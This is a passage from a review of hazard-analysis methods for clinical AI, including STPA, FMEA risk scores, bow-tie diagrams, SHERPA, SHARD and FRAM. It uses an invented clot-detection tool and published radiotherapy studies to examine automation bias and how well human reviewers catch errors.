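
No clinicians took part in the test, and the researchers do not report whether the AI's diagnosis was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed. Without evidence of that link, clinicians cannot use disagreement to decide which outputs to doubt. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that explanation methods can agree on a wrong answer and that disagreement does not necessarily mean the diagnosis is wrong. They also recognise that clinicians might over-rely on the prototype's language-model summaries. A sensible next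 test would compare error rates at high and low agreement on a much larger set of images, before anyone studies whether clinicians respond to the warning.

### Controllers beyond the individual clinician

A hospital's policy can change how much control the clinician has. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI and applied it to three systems, including a Dutch early-warning model, still in development, that uses linear regression to predict sepsis in preterm infants before clinicians suspect it. A clinician makes the final decision, but Rismani and colleagues argue that if the hospital requires physicians to use the warning, the AI constrains their decisions and effectively becomes a controller. The same could happen with the clot finder if the hospital required a second radiologist to approve every decision to reject a flag. The vendor could still describe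 the software as decision support, but the rule would make commission errors more likely.

Rismani and colleagues drew separate boundaries around data collection, model development and use, so their analysis connects decisions made years apart. For example, the team that processes the data might choose the wrong clinical variables, which might lead the model to give a misleading alarm. A physician who does not understand the reason for an alarm could order the wrong laboratory test or make the wrong diagnosis. The losses they considered include the infant's life and privacy and the physician's credibility. Their main sources for this case were a published paper and a meeting with the model's developer and a data scientist, which probably reveal less about work on the ward than observation would.

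They also add a kind of loss scenario that STPA does not usually consider, in which the AI's capabilities change faster than the safeguards around it. Suppose an update lets the clot finder detect smaller clots but makes it worse on scans with late dye. A radiologist who spent three years learning where the old version fails now has a false process model, although nothing on the screen has changed.

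The MIT team's study of the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows that the causes can lie far from the clinician. The department's decision support consists of about 4,000 written rules and does not learn from data. Thomas and colleagues found that the technical team, three or four people who manage the rules, learns of a broken rule mainly when a clinician volunteers a report. Detailed logs disappear after 30 days, so older faults are hard to diagnose. The technical team also receives no structured feedback from investigations of adverse events, even when a rule directly caused the event. Nobody owns the rules once they are in use, though many groups assume that the technical team does.

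Several of the study's scenarios lead to omission errors. If the server is overloaded, the software may skip a check without notifying anyone. A clinician may also type a drug's name into a free-text note, believing that the software will check it for dangerous interactions, when it checks only drugs entered in the proper field. In both cases the clinician may take the lack of an alert as a sign of safety.

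The people who maintain the rules can make the same mistake. *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) describes a case in which a drug's internal code changes but the alert rule still uses the old code. The alert stops appearing, and the technical team may assume the rule still works. Kim, who also worked on the Veterans Affairs study, suggests warning staff not to rely on a rule that nobody has updated.

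Other scenarios lead to under-reliance. Alerts about serious dangers can look the same as trivial ones, so clinicians may dismiss both. They override about 90% of alerts, but that figure includes informational messages whose only button is "OK", so it does not measure how often they reject useful advice. The findings come from interviews at one organisation, and the system studied did not use machine learning, which limits what can be concluded about AI models. A hospital that installs the clot finder could still have the same gaps in feedback and ownership.

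### How much depends on the analyst

An analyst must decide where to draw the system boundary, which actions to examine and what a clinician might plausibly believe. Someone who has never watched a radiologist work at night may not realize that the blank space has three meanings. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, warns that analysts without expertise in human factors may miss critical interactions, and proposes a process to help them.

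Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at lower cost. However, they developed the method and cite only workshop presentations to support the claim. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) tested STPA and two other methods that analyse whole systems. STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability when the same analyst repeated the work and its agreement with a reference analysis were both only weak to moderate. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

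STPA did better in a later comparison by an overlapping team. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) found that it performed best of four methods against a benchmark. Only one analyst used each method, so the result may partly reflect who used STPA. A hospital can reduce its dependence on one person by having two people analyse the same workflow separately and asking radiologists to challenge both lists.

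A thorough analysis also produces many results. Phillips and colleagues identified 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios for their port, which they addressed with 29 measures. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. This does not help much with the clot finder, because nearly every scenario leads to a patient's death or serious injury.

### An analysis without probabilities

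STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, whereas ISO's definition of risk combines severity with probability. Leveson and Thomas consider this omission justified. Calculating the probability of an accident from a chain of failures requires assuming that each failure occurs at random with a stable frequency, and they argue that software and people do not behave that way. They cite a manufacturer that expected a type of aircraft battery failure once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

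Their argument is convincing for design flaws, because a display that always shows a blank when the server is down has no useful failure rate. It is weaker for a task that clinicians repeat thousands of times, because researchers can measure how often clinicians miss a clot or cancer under given conditions. These rates change with the conditions. In one set of cases in the British mammography experiments, readers using the tool missed 59% of the cancers it had missed, and in another set they missed 79% of those it had left unmarked. An analyst can therefore measure the rate under several conditions and use a range.

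A hospital can also use rates to decide which requirement to adopt first. In the earlier clot finder figures, reading every unflagged scan carefully finds one more clot for about every 22 extra hours of work. Suppose instead that the software displays "not assessed" on the 100 blurred scans, which contain eight of the ten missed clots, and radiologists read only those carefully. If careful reading still finds 80% of the clots and skimming finds 40%, they find about three more clots in ten extra hours, or one every three hours. If they ignore the notice half the time, the gain falls to between one and two clots, which the hospital can discover only by measuring.

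## Failure mode and effects analysis, and tests of its scores

An STPA may produce hundreds of scenarios without ranking them. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team scores each possible failure and deals with the highest scores first. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025) examined 62 published radiotherapy analyses in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, and found that 75% used FMEA and about 10% used STPA.

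### From process map to priority number

A team from several professions first maps the work as a sequence of steps. For each step it lists the failure modes, which are the ways the step can go wrong, along with their causes and their effects on the patient. The team then gives each cause three scores from 1 to 10. Occurrence (O) rates how often the failure happens, and severity (S) rates how badly it would harm the patient. The detectability score (D) rates how likely the failure is to go unnoticed until it is too late, so a high score means that it is hard to detect. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

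RPN = O × S × D

Each team chooses a threshold, adds safeguards for the failures that score above it, and then scores those failures again. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the most common threshold was a risk priority number of 100, but some teams set it at 150 or more and others selected the top 20% of failures.

Many radiotherapy teams use a scale from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), which ties O and D to percentages. An O of 3 means that a failure occurs in about 0.05% of cases, and an O of 8 means up to 2%. A D of 2 means that 0.2% of failures go undetected, a D of 5 means 2%, a D of 9 means 20%, and a D of 10 means anything above that. In the earlier invented figures, the clot finder missed 10 clots in 1,000 scans. One row of its FMEA might look like this:

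| Column | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The software analyses the scan | |
| Failure mode | No flag appears on a scan that shows a clot | |
| Cause | The clot is small and scores below the software's threshold | |
| Occurrence | 10 in 1,000 scans, or 1% | O = 8 |
| Effect | The report rules out an embolism and the patient goes untreated | S = 9 |
| Detectability | A radiologist reads every scan, so the team guesses that 2% of these failures go unnoticed | D = 5 |
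| Risk priority number | 8 × 9 × 5 | 360 |

The guess of 2% is much too low under the earlier assumptions. A radiologist who reads carefully overlooks 20% of the clots that the software has missed, which gives a D of 9 and an RPN of 648. A radiologist who skims overlooks 60%, which gives a D of 10 and an RPN of 720. Skimming therefore triples the number of patients who go home with an untreated clot but adds only 11% to the RPN. The scale gives every rate above 20% a D of 10, so it does not distinguish a mediocre check from a nearly useless one.

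In this row, over-reliance affects only the D score. A team can also give over-reliance its own row, where the failure is that the radiologist does not properly search an unflagged scan during the reading step.

### Scores for automated radiotherapy planning

Automated radiotherapy planning is a good test of FMEA because researchers have scored its failures and then run experiments on how often staff catch them. Before radiotherapy, staff take a CT scan and outline the tumour and nearby organs (contouring). They add a margin of a few millimetres around the target to allow for movement and imperfect positioning. A planner sets the beams to give this enlarged target the prescribed dose, and a physician and a medical physicist review the plan before treatment. Software can now do the contouring and planning by itself. Staff enter the prescription and margins, then check and approve the complete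 plan that the software drafts.

Much of the research concerns the Radiation Planning Assistant, which a group at MD Anderson Cancer Center is developing for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) analysed an early version that planned treatment for cervical cancer. Three physicists agreed on scores for 113 causes of failure. One cause, a physician approving a plan without a comprehensive review, scored 3 × 10 × 10 = 300, the fourth-highest RPN.

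The group then estimated the effect of a quality assurance programme of automatic cross-checks and guided manual checks. It assumed, for example, that a check it rated "very effective" would leave 20% of the previously undetected failures undetected. On these assumptions, the average RPN fell from 91 to 68 and the highest from 504 to 315. The missing physician review stayed at 300 because none of the added checks covered it, which moved it up to second place.

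The RPN of 300 depends heavily on the O of 3, which implies that about one plan in 2,000 goes without a comprehensive review. Kisling and colleagues could count the algorithms' errors in tests on about 500 past scans, but they had only their own judgement for failures in the physician's review. If physicians skipped a comprehensive review in just under 1% of plans, O would be 7 and the RPN would be 700, the highest in the analysis.

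European hospitals also rated the human check as risky. De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, asked teams at eight centres to score a hypothetical workflow in which software does everything between the CT scan and a final manual review. To make the centres comparable, the researchers divided each score by that centre's highest score, giving risks from 0 to 1. For each step, they then averaged the highest risk from each centre. Manual review had the highest average, at 0.46, followed by automatic contouring at 0.44. The software that runs the workflow averaged 0.07.

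The centres varied too much for the difference between 0.46 and 0.44 to be meaningful, but the gap between manual review and the software that runs the workflow is large. The workflow had no automatic checks, so only manual review could catch an error before it reached the patient, which probably raised the score for manual review. De Kerf and colleagues say reviewers most need to catch medium-sized errors, because large errors are easy to see and small ones do little harm.

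In *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools*, Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021) scored the Radiation Planning Assistant again over twenty 90-minute meetings. They listed automation bias among the causes of the ten highest-scoring failures. After simplifying the interface and improving the training, they rescored the failures, and the highest RPN fell from 486 to 288. They conclude that FMEA is an effective way to reduce risk. But the new scores were also estimates, so the fall reflects what the team expected from its changes and doesn't show whether staff caught more errors.

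### What reviewers catch when researchers plant errors

Researchers can test how well staff catch errors by having them review treatment plans that contain known errors. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, gave eight physicists ten automatically generated plans each. Half of the plans contained a serious error, such as treatment of the wrong side of the body. The physicists found 27 of the 40 errors (68%). At least two weeks later, they reviewed ten other plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%). Everyone used the checklist second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

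The physicists complained about the checklist's length, and the researchers cut it to 18 items. They then randomly assigned trainee physicists to work with or without it. Eight trainees without the checklist found 21 of 40 errors (53%), and six with it found 21 of 30 (70%), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Some trainees in the checklist group dropped out, which made the groups uneven and weakens the comparison. The researchers had also used the same FMEA to write the checklist and choose the errors, so the checklist directed trainees towards the kinds of error in the test. It would probably help less with failures the FMEA team had not anticipated.

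In another experiment, reported in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues could compare their own D scores with what reviewers did. The researchers told participants that they were evaluating the software's usability and did not mention errors. In one test, the form that instructs the software listed the wrong lymph nodes for a patient with head and neck cancer. The FMEA team had given this error a D of 2, but two of four trainee physicians missed it. If the first check misses about half of such errors, later checks must catch 99.6% of those it misses for a D of 2 to be right. The trainees said that the form was too condensed. After the researchers separated the left and right sides of the neck on the form, five new trainees all caught the error.

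In a different test, ten slices were missing from the outline of a target. This error had a detectability score (D) of 5, and every physicist in the final round missed it. They had approved the outlines on a screen that looks like a check on the process map, but they regarded it as a file upload step and considered contours the physician's responsibility. The researchers decided not to rely on that step to catch contouring errors. In a third test, a radiation therapist noticed every error and named it aloud, but was distracted by something in the room and approved all the scans anyway.

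Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested whether physicists notice when someone has given the software wrong instructions. To simulate user error, the researchers entered a wrong dose or margin for five of 20 prostate cancer plans, and the software carried the errors through into complete plans. The resulting plans looked sound. A plan with a 3 mm margin, where the hospital's standard called for 4 to 6 mm, met its dose targets because the software had planned for the smaller volume. Measured against the correct volume, the dose covering 98% of the prostate target was typically 56.2 gray, just below the required 57.

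Five physicists from one institution reviewed the 20 plans. Two never commented on margins and so missed all four wrong ones. The other three caught all four but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct margins. The physicist with 14 false alarms flagged 18 plans in all. A random selection of 18 plans would include all four wrong ones 63% of the time, so this physicist's perfect detection rate is weak evidence of skill. A D score is based only on misses, so this physicist would get the best possible score, although colleagues would probably soon stop acting on the flags.

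Even a careful physicist could have trouble checking the margins, which are three-dimensional and hard to measure by hand. One physicist recreated them in another program but ran into small differences between the two programs. Adding "NonStandardMargin" to the names of the altered targets did not help, possibly because nobody expected to find that information in a name.

Wrong prescriptions were easier to spot, and nobody questioned a correct one, but the paper's text and its table of plans disagree on how many were wrong. The text reports one wrong prescription in the first ten plans, two in the second ten, and an overall detection rate of 80%. The table shows only one in each set. Four physicists caught the error in the first set, and three caught what the text counts as two errors in the second. If the table is right, the physicists made 7 of 10 possible detections, or 70%.

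The last column below converts each miss rate into the D score it would imply if this were the only check.

| Planted errors and reviewers | Missed | Implied D |
|---|---|---|
| Serious planning errors, physicists without a checklist | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 10 |
| Serious planning errors, physicists with a checklist | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 7 to 8 |
| Serious planning errors, trainees without a checklist | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 10 |
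| Serious planning errors, trainees with a checklist | 9 of 30 (30%) | 10 |
| Wrong lymph nodes, original form | 2 of 4 (50%) | 10 |
| Missing contour slices, final round | All | 10 |
| Wrong margins, five physicists | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 |
| Wrong prescriptions, five physicists | 20% or 30% | 9 or 10 |

These figures do not prove the teams' D scores wrong, because a D score covers every check between the failure and the patient, and each experiment tested only one. The checklist paper cites earlier work by Ford and colleagues, in which the physicist's review caught 63% of errors and all the checks together caught 97%. The clot finder has no such series of checks after the radiologist signs the report, so the radiologist's miss rate is close to the whole system's miss rate.

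### What the multiplication hides

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, argue that the RPN is mathematically unsound because its scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. The effect of a one-point change also depends on the other scores. Raising the severity from 3 to 4 when the other two scores are both 8 increases the RPN from 192 to 256, but raising it from 8 to 9 when the others are 3 and 8 increases the RPN from 192 to only 216.

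Tying ranks to percentages, as the AAPM does, helps only partly, because the steps are uneven. Moving D from 1 to 2 doubles the RPN, while the share of undetected failures rises twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%. The RPN can still give a rough order of priority when the scores are roughly right, and a rough order is all a team needs, according to many of the analyses that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed. But if a team gives a D of 2 to a check that deserves a 10, the RPN is only a fifth of what it should be, and a failure that belongs at the top of the list can end up near the bottom.

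Different risks can also have the same RPN. A simplified FMEA of a medical AI in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024) includes two causes of a clinician misinterpreting the data. Human error scores 3 × 10 × 4 = 120, and faulty AI output scores 6 × 10 × 2 = 120. A team that followed the RPN would treat them as equally urgent, although faulty output is expected to occur more often. The scores are equal only because faulty output has a D of 2, meaning that clinicians are expected to notice nearly always when the AI is wrong. With a D of 10, it would score 600. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, physicians gave up 35% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed with them and was wrong.

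Scores also depend on who gives them and on which scale. A failure that staff detect 60% to 70% of the time has a D of 4 on the intensive-care scale in *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, but a D of 10 on the AAPM's scale. Hindmarsh and colleagues therefore advise against comparing RPNs between hospitals. Teams often don't record their disagreements. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), two physicists scored each failure separately and the team then settled on one figure, but nobody formally recorded how far the two had differed.

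A team cannot score a failure that it has not listed. Two hospital teams each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, and Shebl and colleagues compared the results with three years of incident reports. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which accounted for 7 of the 22 relevant incidents. Incident reports are also incomplete, but they are an easy way to find gaps in the list.

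Describing each failure in its own row creates a further problem for analyzing over-reliance. Suppose the clot finder's FMEA has separate rows for small clots, blurred scans, late dye and server failures, each with a low D because a radiologist reads every scan. If radiologists start to skim unflagged scans, all four D scores become wrong at once, but nothing in the table connects them. Kisling and colleagues' analysis has the same structure. Two rows for badly shaped beams had a D of 4 after the team added its checks. The team still considered the physician's review vital for catching those errors, but listed a missing review as a separate failure.

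Some teams add a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a harmful outcome and traces back the failures that could combine to cause it. For example, a fault tree can show that a clot goes undetected when the software and the radiologist both miss it. To calculate the probability of this outcome, an analyst must multiply the software's miss rate by the radiologist's miss rate for clots that the software has missed, rather than by the radiologist's overall miss rate.

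The easiest way to lower an RPN on paper is to add another check, because that reduces D. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that 54% of the analyses recommended checks of some kind and that very few proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of a failure. Most of the remedies added work, which could make over-reliance worse because staff with more to check have less time for each item. Court and colleagues are instead making the error less likely by changing their software to fill in each hospital's usual margins and warn users who alter them.

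### Replacing a guessed score with a measured one

A hospital that checks the same thing twice can estimate D from its own records. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, count the errors caught by a first check (N₁) and by a second check of the same plans (N₂). If each check catches a share c of the errors that reach it, then:

c = 1 − N₂/N₁

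total errors = N₁² ÷ (N₁ − N₂)

At Kim and colleagues' clinic, the first check caught eight dose calculation errors and the second caught two more. From these counts, each check catches an estimated 75% of errors (c = 75%), and the 2,358 plans contained about 11 errors, one of which escaped both checks. An error has a 25% chance of escaping one check and about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.25) of escaping both, which corresponds to a detectability score (D) of about 6. A published consensus score had implied a 2% chance of escaping both. Kim and colleagues had so few errors to count that they do not consider the two figures inconsistent.

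The method assumes that both checks are equally good, but over-reliance can weaken the second check and make the formula overstate the detection rate. Suppose there were 20 errors and the first reviewer caught eight. The second reviewer trusted the first, looked less carefully and caught two of the remaining 12. The formula still gives a detection rate of 75% and a total of 11 errors, although ten errors reached patients. If the second reviewer had caught none, the formula would have given a detection rate of 100%. Kim and colleagues cite a clinic whose second review found no errors, which by this reasoning implies a D of 1, but the record would look the same if the second reviewer had stopped looking.

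Planted errors avoid this problem because the researcher knows how many there are. They are most useful for exposing scores that are too low, which may take only a few reviewers, as with the wrong lymph nodes. Confirming that a low score is right takes far more reviewers. Five trainees caught the error on the redesigned form, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 20% of errors, a hospital needs 14 tests without a miss. For 2%, it needs about 150, and for 0.2%, about 1,500. A hospital with a handful of volunteers therefore cannot justify a D of 2 for any human check.

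A hospital could test the clot finder before deployment by building a practice worklist of unflagged scans. The worklist should include scans with clots the software actually missed, mixed with several hundred clear scans so that the test also reveals false alarms. Radiologists should read the scans at the pace of a normal shift, knowing that tests take place but not which scans contain a clot.

Suppose the radiologists miss 20 of 50 such clots, or 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. Every value in that range gives a D of 10, so the test is precise enough to set the score. The percentage is more useful than the score because the hospital can multiply it by the software's miss rate. With 10 software misses per 1,000 scans, about four patients per 1,000 would receive a report that wrongly rules out an embolism, and one of them would be seriously harmed if the earlier figure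 of one in four is right. If a lighter workload cut the radiologists' miss rate to 20%, half as many patients would be harmed in this way, but the RPN would fall only from 720 to 648.

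## Bow-tie diagrams, task analysis and models of everyday work

An FMEA gives each failure its own row, which makes it hard to see that several rows depend on the same radiologist. Other methods show those connections, or start from the work people do. Researchers on the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project used three of them to look for safety problems in automated drug infusions in intensive care: an NHS approach built on bow-tie diagrams; the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which goes through a person's task step by step; and FRAM. Mark Sujan and colleagues also described four scenarios with different levels of automation to explore how the people affected saw the risks.

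One method may not be enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a pump sets a patient's insulin dose from hourly blood sugar readings while a nurse supervises. The patient is also fed through a tube. Staff stop the feed to take the patient for a scan, but the pump keeps delivering insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low before the next reading.

An analyst using a bow-tie would put the low blood sugar in the middle and ask which alarms and checks should prevent it or limit the injury. An analyst using SHERPA would go through the nurse's steps and might notice that the nurse can forget to pause the pump. But if the instructions leave out that step because the pump is supposed to manage the dose by itself, the analyst has no such step to examine. FRAM is more likely to reveal the problem because the analyst has to write down everything the dosing depends on, including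 a feed that someone else controls. However, FRAM gives little help in judging whether the alarm is good enough.

The University of York team recommended analysing hazards at the level of the clinical pathway or system. It also asked developers to design for handovers between clinicians and automation, and for variation in how people work. In the insulin example, analysing the pump alone would have shown that it was working as designed.

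### A bow-tie for a missed clot

An analyst builds a bow-tie around a top event, the point at which people lose control of a hazard. The Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis*, a guide to using the method in healthcare, suggests one top event per diagram and advises teams to agree on definitions before they start. For the clot finder, the top event could be a radiologist signing a report that rules out an embolism the patient has. Its causes go on the left, such as a clot too small to reach the software's threshold, dye that arrived late, or a server failure that left the scan unprocessed. Its consequences, late treatment and collapse from a larger clot, go on the right. A ward doctor who questions a report that doesn't fit the patient's symptoms is a safeguard on the right.

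The radiologist's reading belongs on all three lines on the left. It is a single safeguard, so a long queue weakens it on every line at once, but someone who draws it three times may count it as three. Bow-ties show such influences as degradation factors, which make a safeguard less reliable without necessarily making it fail. Skimming when no flag appears is one example. Once it is on the diagram, the team can look for ways to keep the reading thorough, such as a limit on scans per shift.

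The guide reproduces six criteria by McLeod and Bowie for judging a safeguard. The right-hand column applies them to the radiologist's reading of unflagged scans.

| Criterion | Radiologist's reading of unflagged scans |
|---|---|
| Is someone responsible for it? | The radiologist is responsible for each report, but possibly nobody for the overall miss rate |
| Can the team trace it to the local management system? | Only if the hospital has a written reading rule |
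| Is it specific to the threat? | Yes, if the radiologist searches for clots and does not merely confirm the software's result |
| Is it independent of the other safeguards? | No; the absence of a flag affects the search, and small clots are hard for both reader and software |
| Could it prevent the event if everything else failed? | Often, but not reliably |
| Can someone audit it? | Computer logs show that the radiologist opened the images, not that they searched them |

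A training session or a warning in the manual would fail the fifth criterion, because neither can stop a wrong report by itself. McLeod and Bowie distinguish such supporting measures from true barriers. A diagram with many supporting measures can look reassuring even when only one tired person can stop the software's error from reaching the patient.

Independence matters just as much when a hospital adds a second check, but a bow-tie diagram doesn't show whether the two checks fail independently. Suppose another radiologist reads every unflagged scan before the report goes out. If each radiologist misses 40% of the clots the software has missed, and their errors are independent, 16 of 100 such clots get past both. But the second radiologist also sees no flag and has trouble with the same small arteries. If the second radiologist misses 30 of the 40 clots that the first one missed, 30 of 100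 get past both.

Experience in hospitals gives some reason to distrust a row of safeguards. The Health Economics Unit cites Mullins and colleagues, who examined a radiotherapy quality assurance programme after 12 incidents and found that no single control would detect errors as robustly as expected. In an intensive care unit, Kerckhoffs and colleagues used bow-ties to find 79 missing safeguards that staff could put in place against three types of event. That count measures how many ideas the method produced, not how much safer patients would be. A Dutch team working on medication safety found so many risks that it had trouble choosing safeguards, and did better after it narrowed the analysis to a few problems.

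The guide also advises teams to find out why an existing safeguard has degraded before adding another, since the new one may degrade for the same reason. If radiologists skim because the queue is too long, a second reader with an equally long queue will probably skim too.

### Automation bias as the central event

In *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and used a bow-tie diagram to examine the causes and consequences of automation bias in AI decision support. They propose preventive measures for the design of the AI model and measures to limit the effects after deployment. They conclude that reducing automation bias takes a combination of technology, regulation and cooperation between developers and clinicians.

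The diagram comes from a literature review, so it can suggest causes and safeguards to consider, but it can't show how much protection each safeguard gives. Abdelwanis and colleagues leave that measurement to future research. A hospital that copied their safeguards into its risk file would still have to test them with its own staff.

A bow-tie diagram devoted to automation bias has room for the reasons clinicians over-rely on software, and it can serve many products. In a diagram for one product, those reasons may be reduced to a single box marked "human error". But automation bias is a tendency rather than an event, so a hospital cannot count and investigate cases of it as it can wrong reports. It can only infer the bias by comparing how clinicians perform with and without the software.

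The diagram also leaves out harm that has other causes. In the earlier count of missed clots, most of the unexpected misses came from scans that were hard for both the software and the radiologist, or from dismissed flags. A bow-tie with an incorrect report in the middle can include these causes too, with automation bias as one of the influences that weaken the radiologist's reading.

Analysts also need to place each safeguard on the correct side of the diagram, according to whether it acts before or after the top event for a given patient. A hospital's limit on scans per shift belongs on the left because it helps to prevent wrong reports, even though the hospital sets it after deploying the software.

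### Errors in the radiologist's task

A bow-tie treats the radiologist's reading as one safeguard, whereas SHERPA examines its individual steps. The analyst first does a hierarchical task analysis, which divides a goal into subgoals and steps, then classifies each step as action, information retrieval, checking, selection or communication. Each class has its own list of possible errors. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, which applied SHERPA to a procedure for placing a breathing tube through the neck, lists 24 across the five classes, including acting in the wrong direction, checking at the wrong time and failing to pass on information.

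For each plausible error, the analyst describes the consequences, looks for a later step that could correct it, rates the error's likelihood and seriousness, and proposes a remedy. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, seven participants did this in three focus groups lasting 57 to 85 minutes. They rated likelihood and seriousness only as low, medium or high, which avoids the false precision of FMEA's ten-point scales but still depends on their judgement.

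Part of a SHERPA for the clot finder might look like this:

| Step | Error | Consequence | Chance to put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the software has processed the scan | Check omitted | The radiologist takes a blank space to mean "no clot" | A full reading of the scan |
| Follow the arteries through both lungs | Check incomplete | The radiologist does not see a clot in a side branch | None before the report goes out |
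| Choose a result on the reporting form | Wrong selection | A streak of dye becomes an embolism in the record | The ward doctor asks how certain the finding is |
| Tell the ward doctor about any doubt | Communication incomplete | The ward doctor treats a doubtful finding as firm | A further test, if someone orders one |

The last column is especially useful for analysing over-reliance. A radiologist who forgets to confirm that the software has run can still find the clot by reading the scan in full. No later step would catch an incomplete search, so a hospital that can afford only one new safeguard should probably add it to the search step.

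The method handles judgement less well. In the British mammography research, some readers saw an abnormality and treated the missing mark as evidence against recalling the patient. Those readers had retrieved the information and completed the check, so an analyst could only record a wrong selection, which doesn't show that the software influenced the choice. "Check incomplete" is similarly vague, because it covers both a radiologist who runs out of time and one who has learned to trust the software. A smaller workload would help the first radiologist but might do little for the second.

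As automation increases, SHERPA also has fewer steps to analyse. When a nurse programs an infusion pump by hand, the task has many distinct steps, each of which can go wrong in a recognisable way. When the pump sets its own dose, the nurse's task may be just "supervise the pump". An analyst can list "check omitted" as an error for that step, but this doesn't specify what the nurse should look for, how often, or what would draw attention to a problem in time.

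### Guide words and sepsis treatment

SHERPA's lists of errors prompt the analyst to think of ways a person can go wrong, and guide-word methods do the same for equipment and software. One such method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), comes from the chemical industry. A team works through a plant's design pipe by pipe, combining guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with properties such as flow and pressure. For "no flow", the team asks what could block the pipe and what would happen next.

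SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts this to software. The analyst takes each flow of information and considers omission, commission, early or late arrival, and wrong values. In SHARD, omission means the software gives no output when it should, and commission means it gives one when it shouldn't. A wrong value is coarse if the recipient could recognise it as wrong, and subtle if not. This distinction makes SHARD well suited to analysing over-reliance, since a clinician's check protects mainly against coarse errors.

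The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* project studied how to assure the safety of AI decision support for sepsis in intensive care, and used experts' knowledge to define safety rules. Such software might recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The table applies SHARD's guide words to one recommendation.

| Guide word | Possible deviation | Would the clinician notice? |
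|---|---|---|
| Omission | No recommendation appears | Probably, if the screen shows that one is due |
| Commission | A dose appears for a patient who should not have the drug | Only by considering the patient's condition |
| Late | The dose is based on blood pressure from an hour ago | Only if the screen shows the time of the reading |
| Coarse wrong value | The dose is ten times the usual maximum | Very probably |
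| Subtle wrong value | The dose is within the normal range but far above what the patient now receives | Only by comparing it with the current infusion |

The subtle error in the last row can be dangerous because a sudden change of dose can make blood pressure swing sharply, even when the old and new doses are both ordinary. An analyst who asks only whether each recommended dose is too high or too low may overlook this error, so the guide words also need to cover changes between doses.

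A sharp change in dose can also be a hazard at two points, when the software recommends it and when the patient receives it. Only the clinician's decision separates the two, so a developer whose analysis ends at the recommendation has assumed something about how clinicians will respond. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' simulation said they would stop most unsafe sepsis doses, but those doses were extreme.

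A developer could reduce both hazards by limiting how far a recommended dose can differ from the current one. Unlike a reminder to check, this limit protects patients even when the clinician is distracted. But a patient whose blood pressure collapses may need a large increase at once, and software that cannot recommend one will give bad advice to a clinician who relies on it. The developer therefore needs to have experts set the limit and to test how the software behaves when patients deteriorate quickly.

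"Late" may be the most useful guide word for the clot finder, because it prompts the analyst to consider a flag that appears after the radiologist has signed the report. But the analyst can't use SHARD to explain why a radiologist would sign before the software had finished.

### What happens on a busy night

FRAM starts from the idea that people constantly adjust their work to the time, equipment and information they have. In *Where the rubber meets the road*, Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015) explain that most of these adjustments succeed and look correct afterwards, while the few that fail look like errors. They distinguish work-as-imagined (how the people who write procedures think the job goes) from work-as-done.

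The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each one under six aspects. The output of one function may be the input, precondition or control of another, and these links form the model. The table describes one function, reading an unflagged scan, as it might appear in a written procedure and as staff might describe it in an interview.

| Aspect | Work-as-imagined | Work-as-done on a busy night |
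|---|---|---|
| Input: what starts the function | The software finishes and shows no flag | The radiologist opens the next scan, whether or not the software has finished |
| Output: what it produces | A report based on a full search | A report based on a quick look |
| Precondition: what must be in place first | The patient's earlier scans have loaded | Earlier scans load slowly, so the radiologist does without them |
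| Resource: what it uses | One radiologist | One radiologist who also answers calls from the wards |
| Control: what guides it | A rule to read every scan in full | The manager's count of reports per shift |
| Time: what limits it | The hospital's time limit for reports | The next urgent call |

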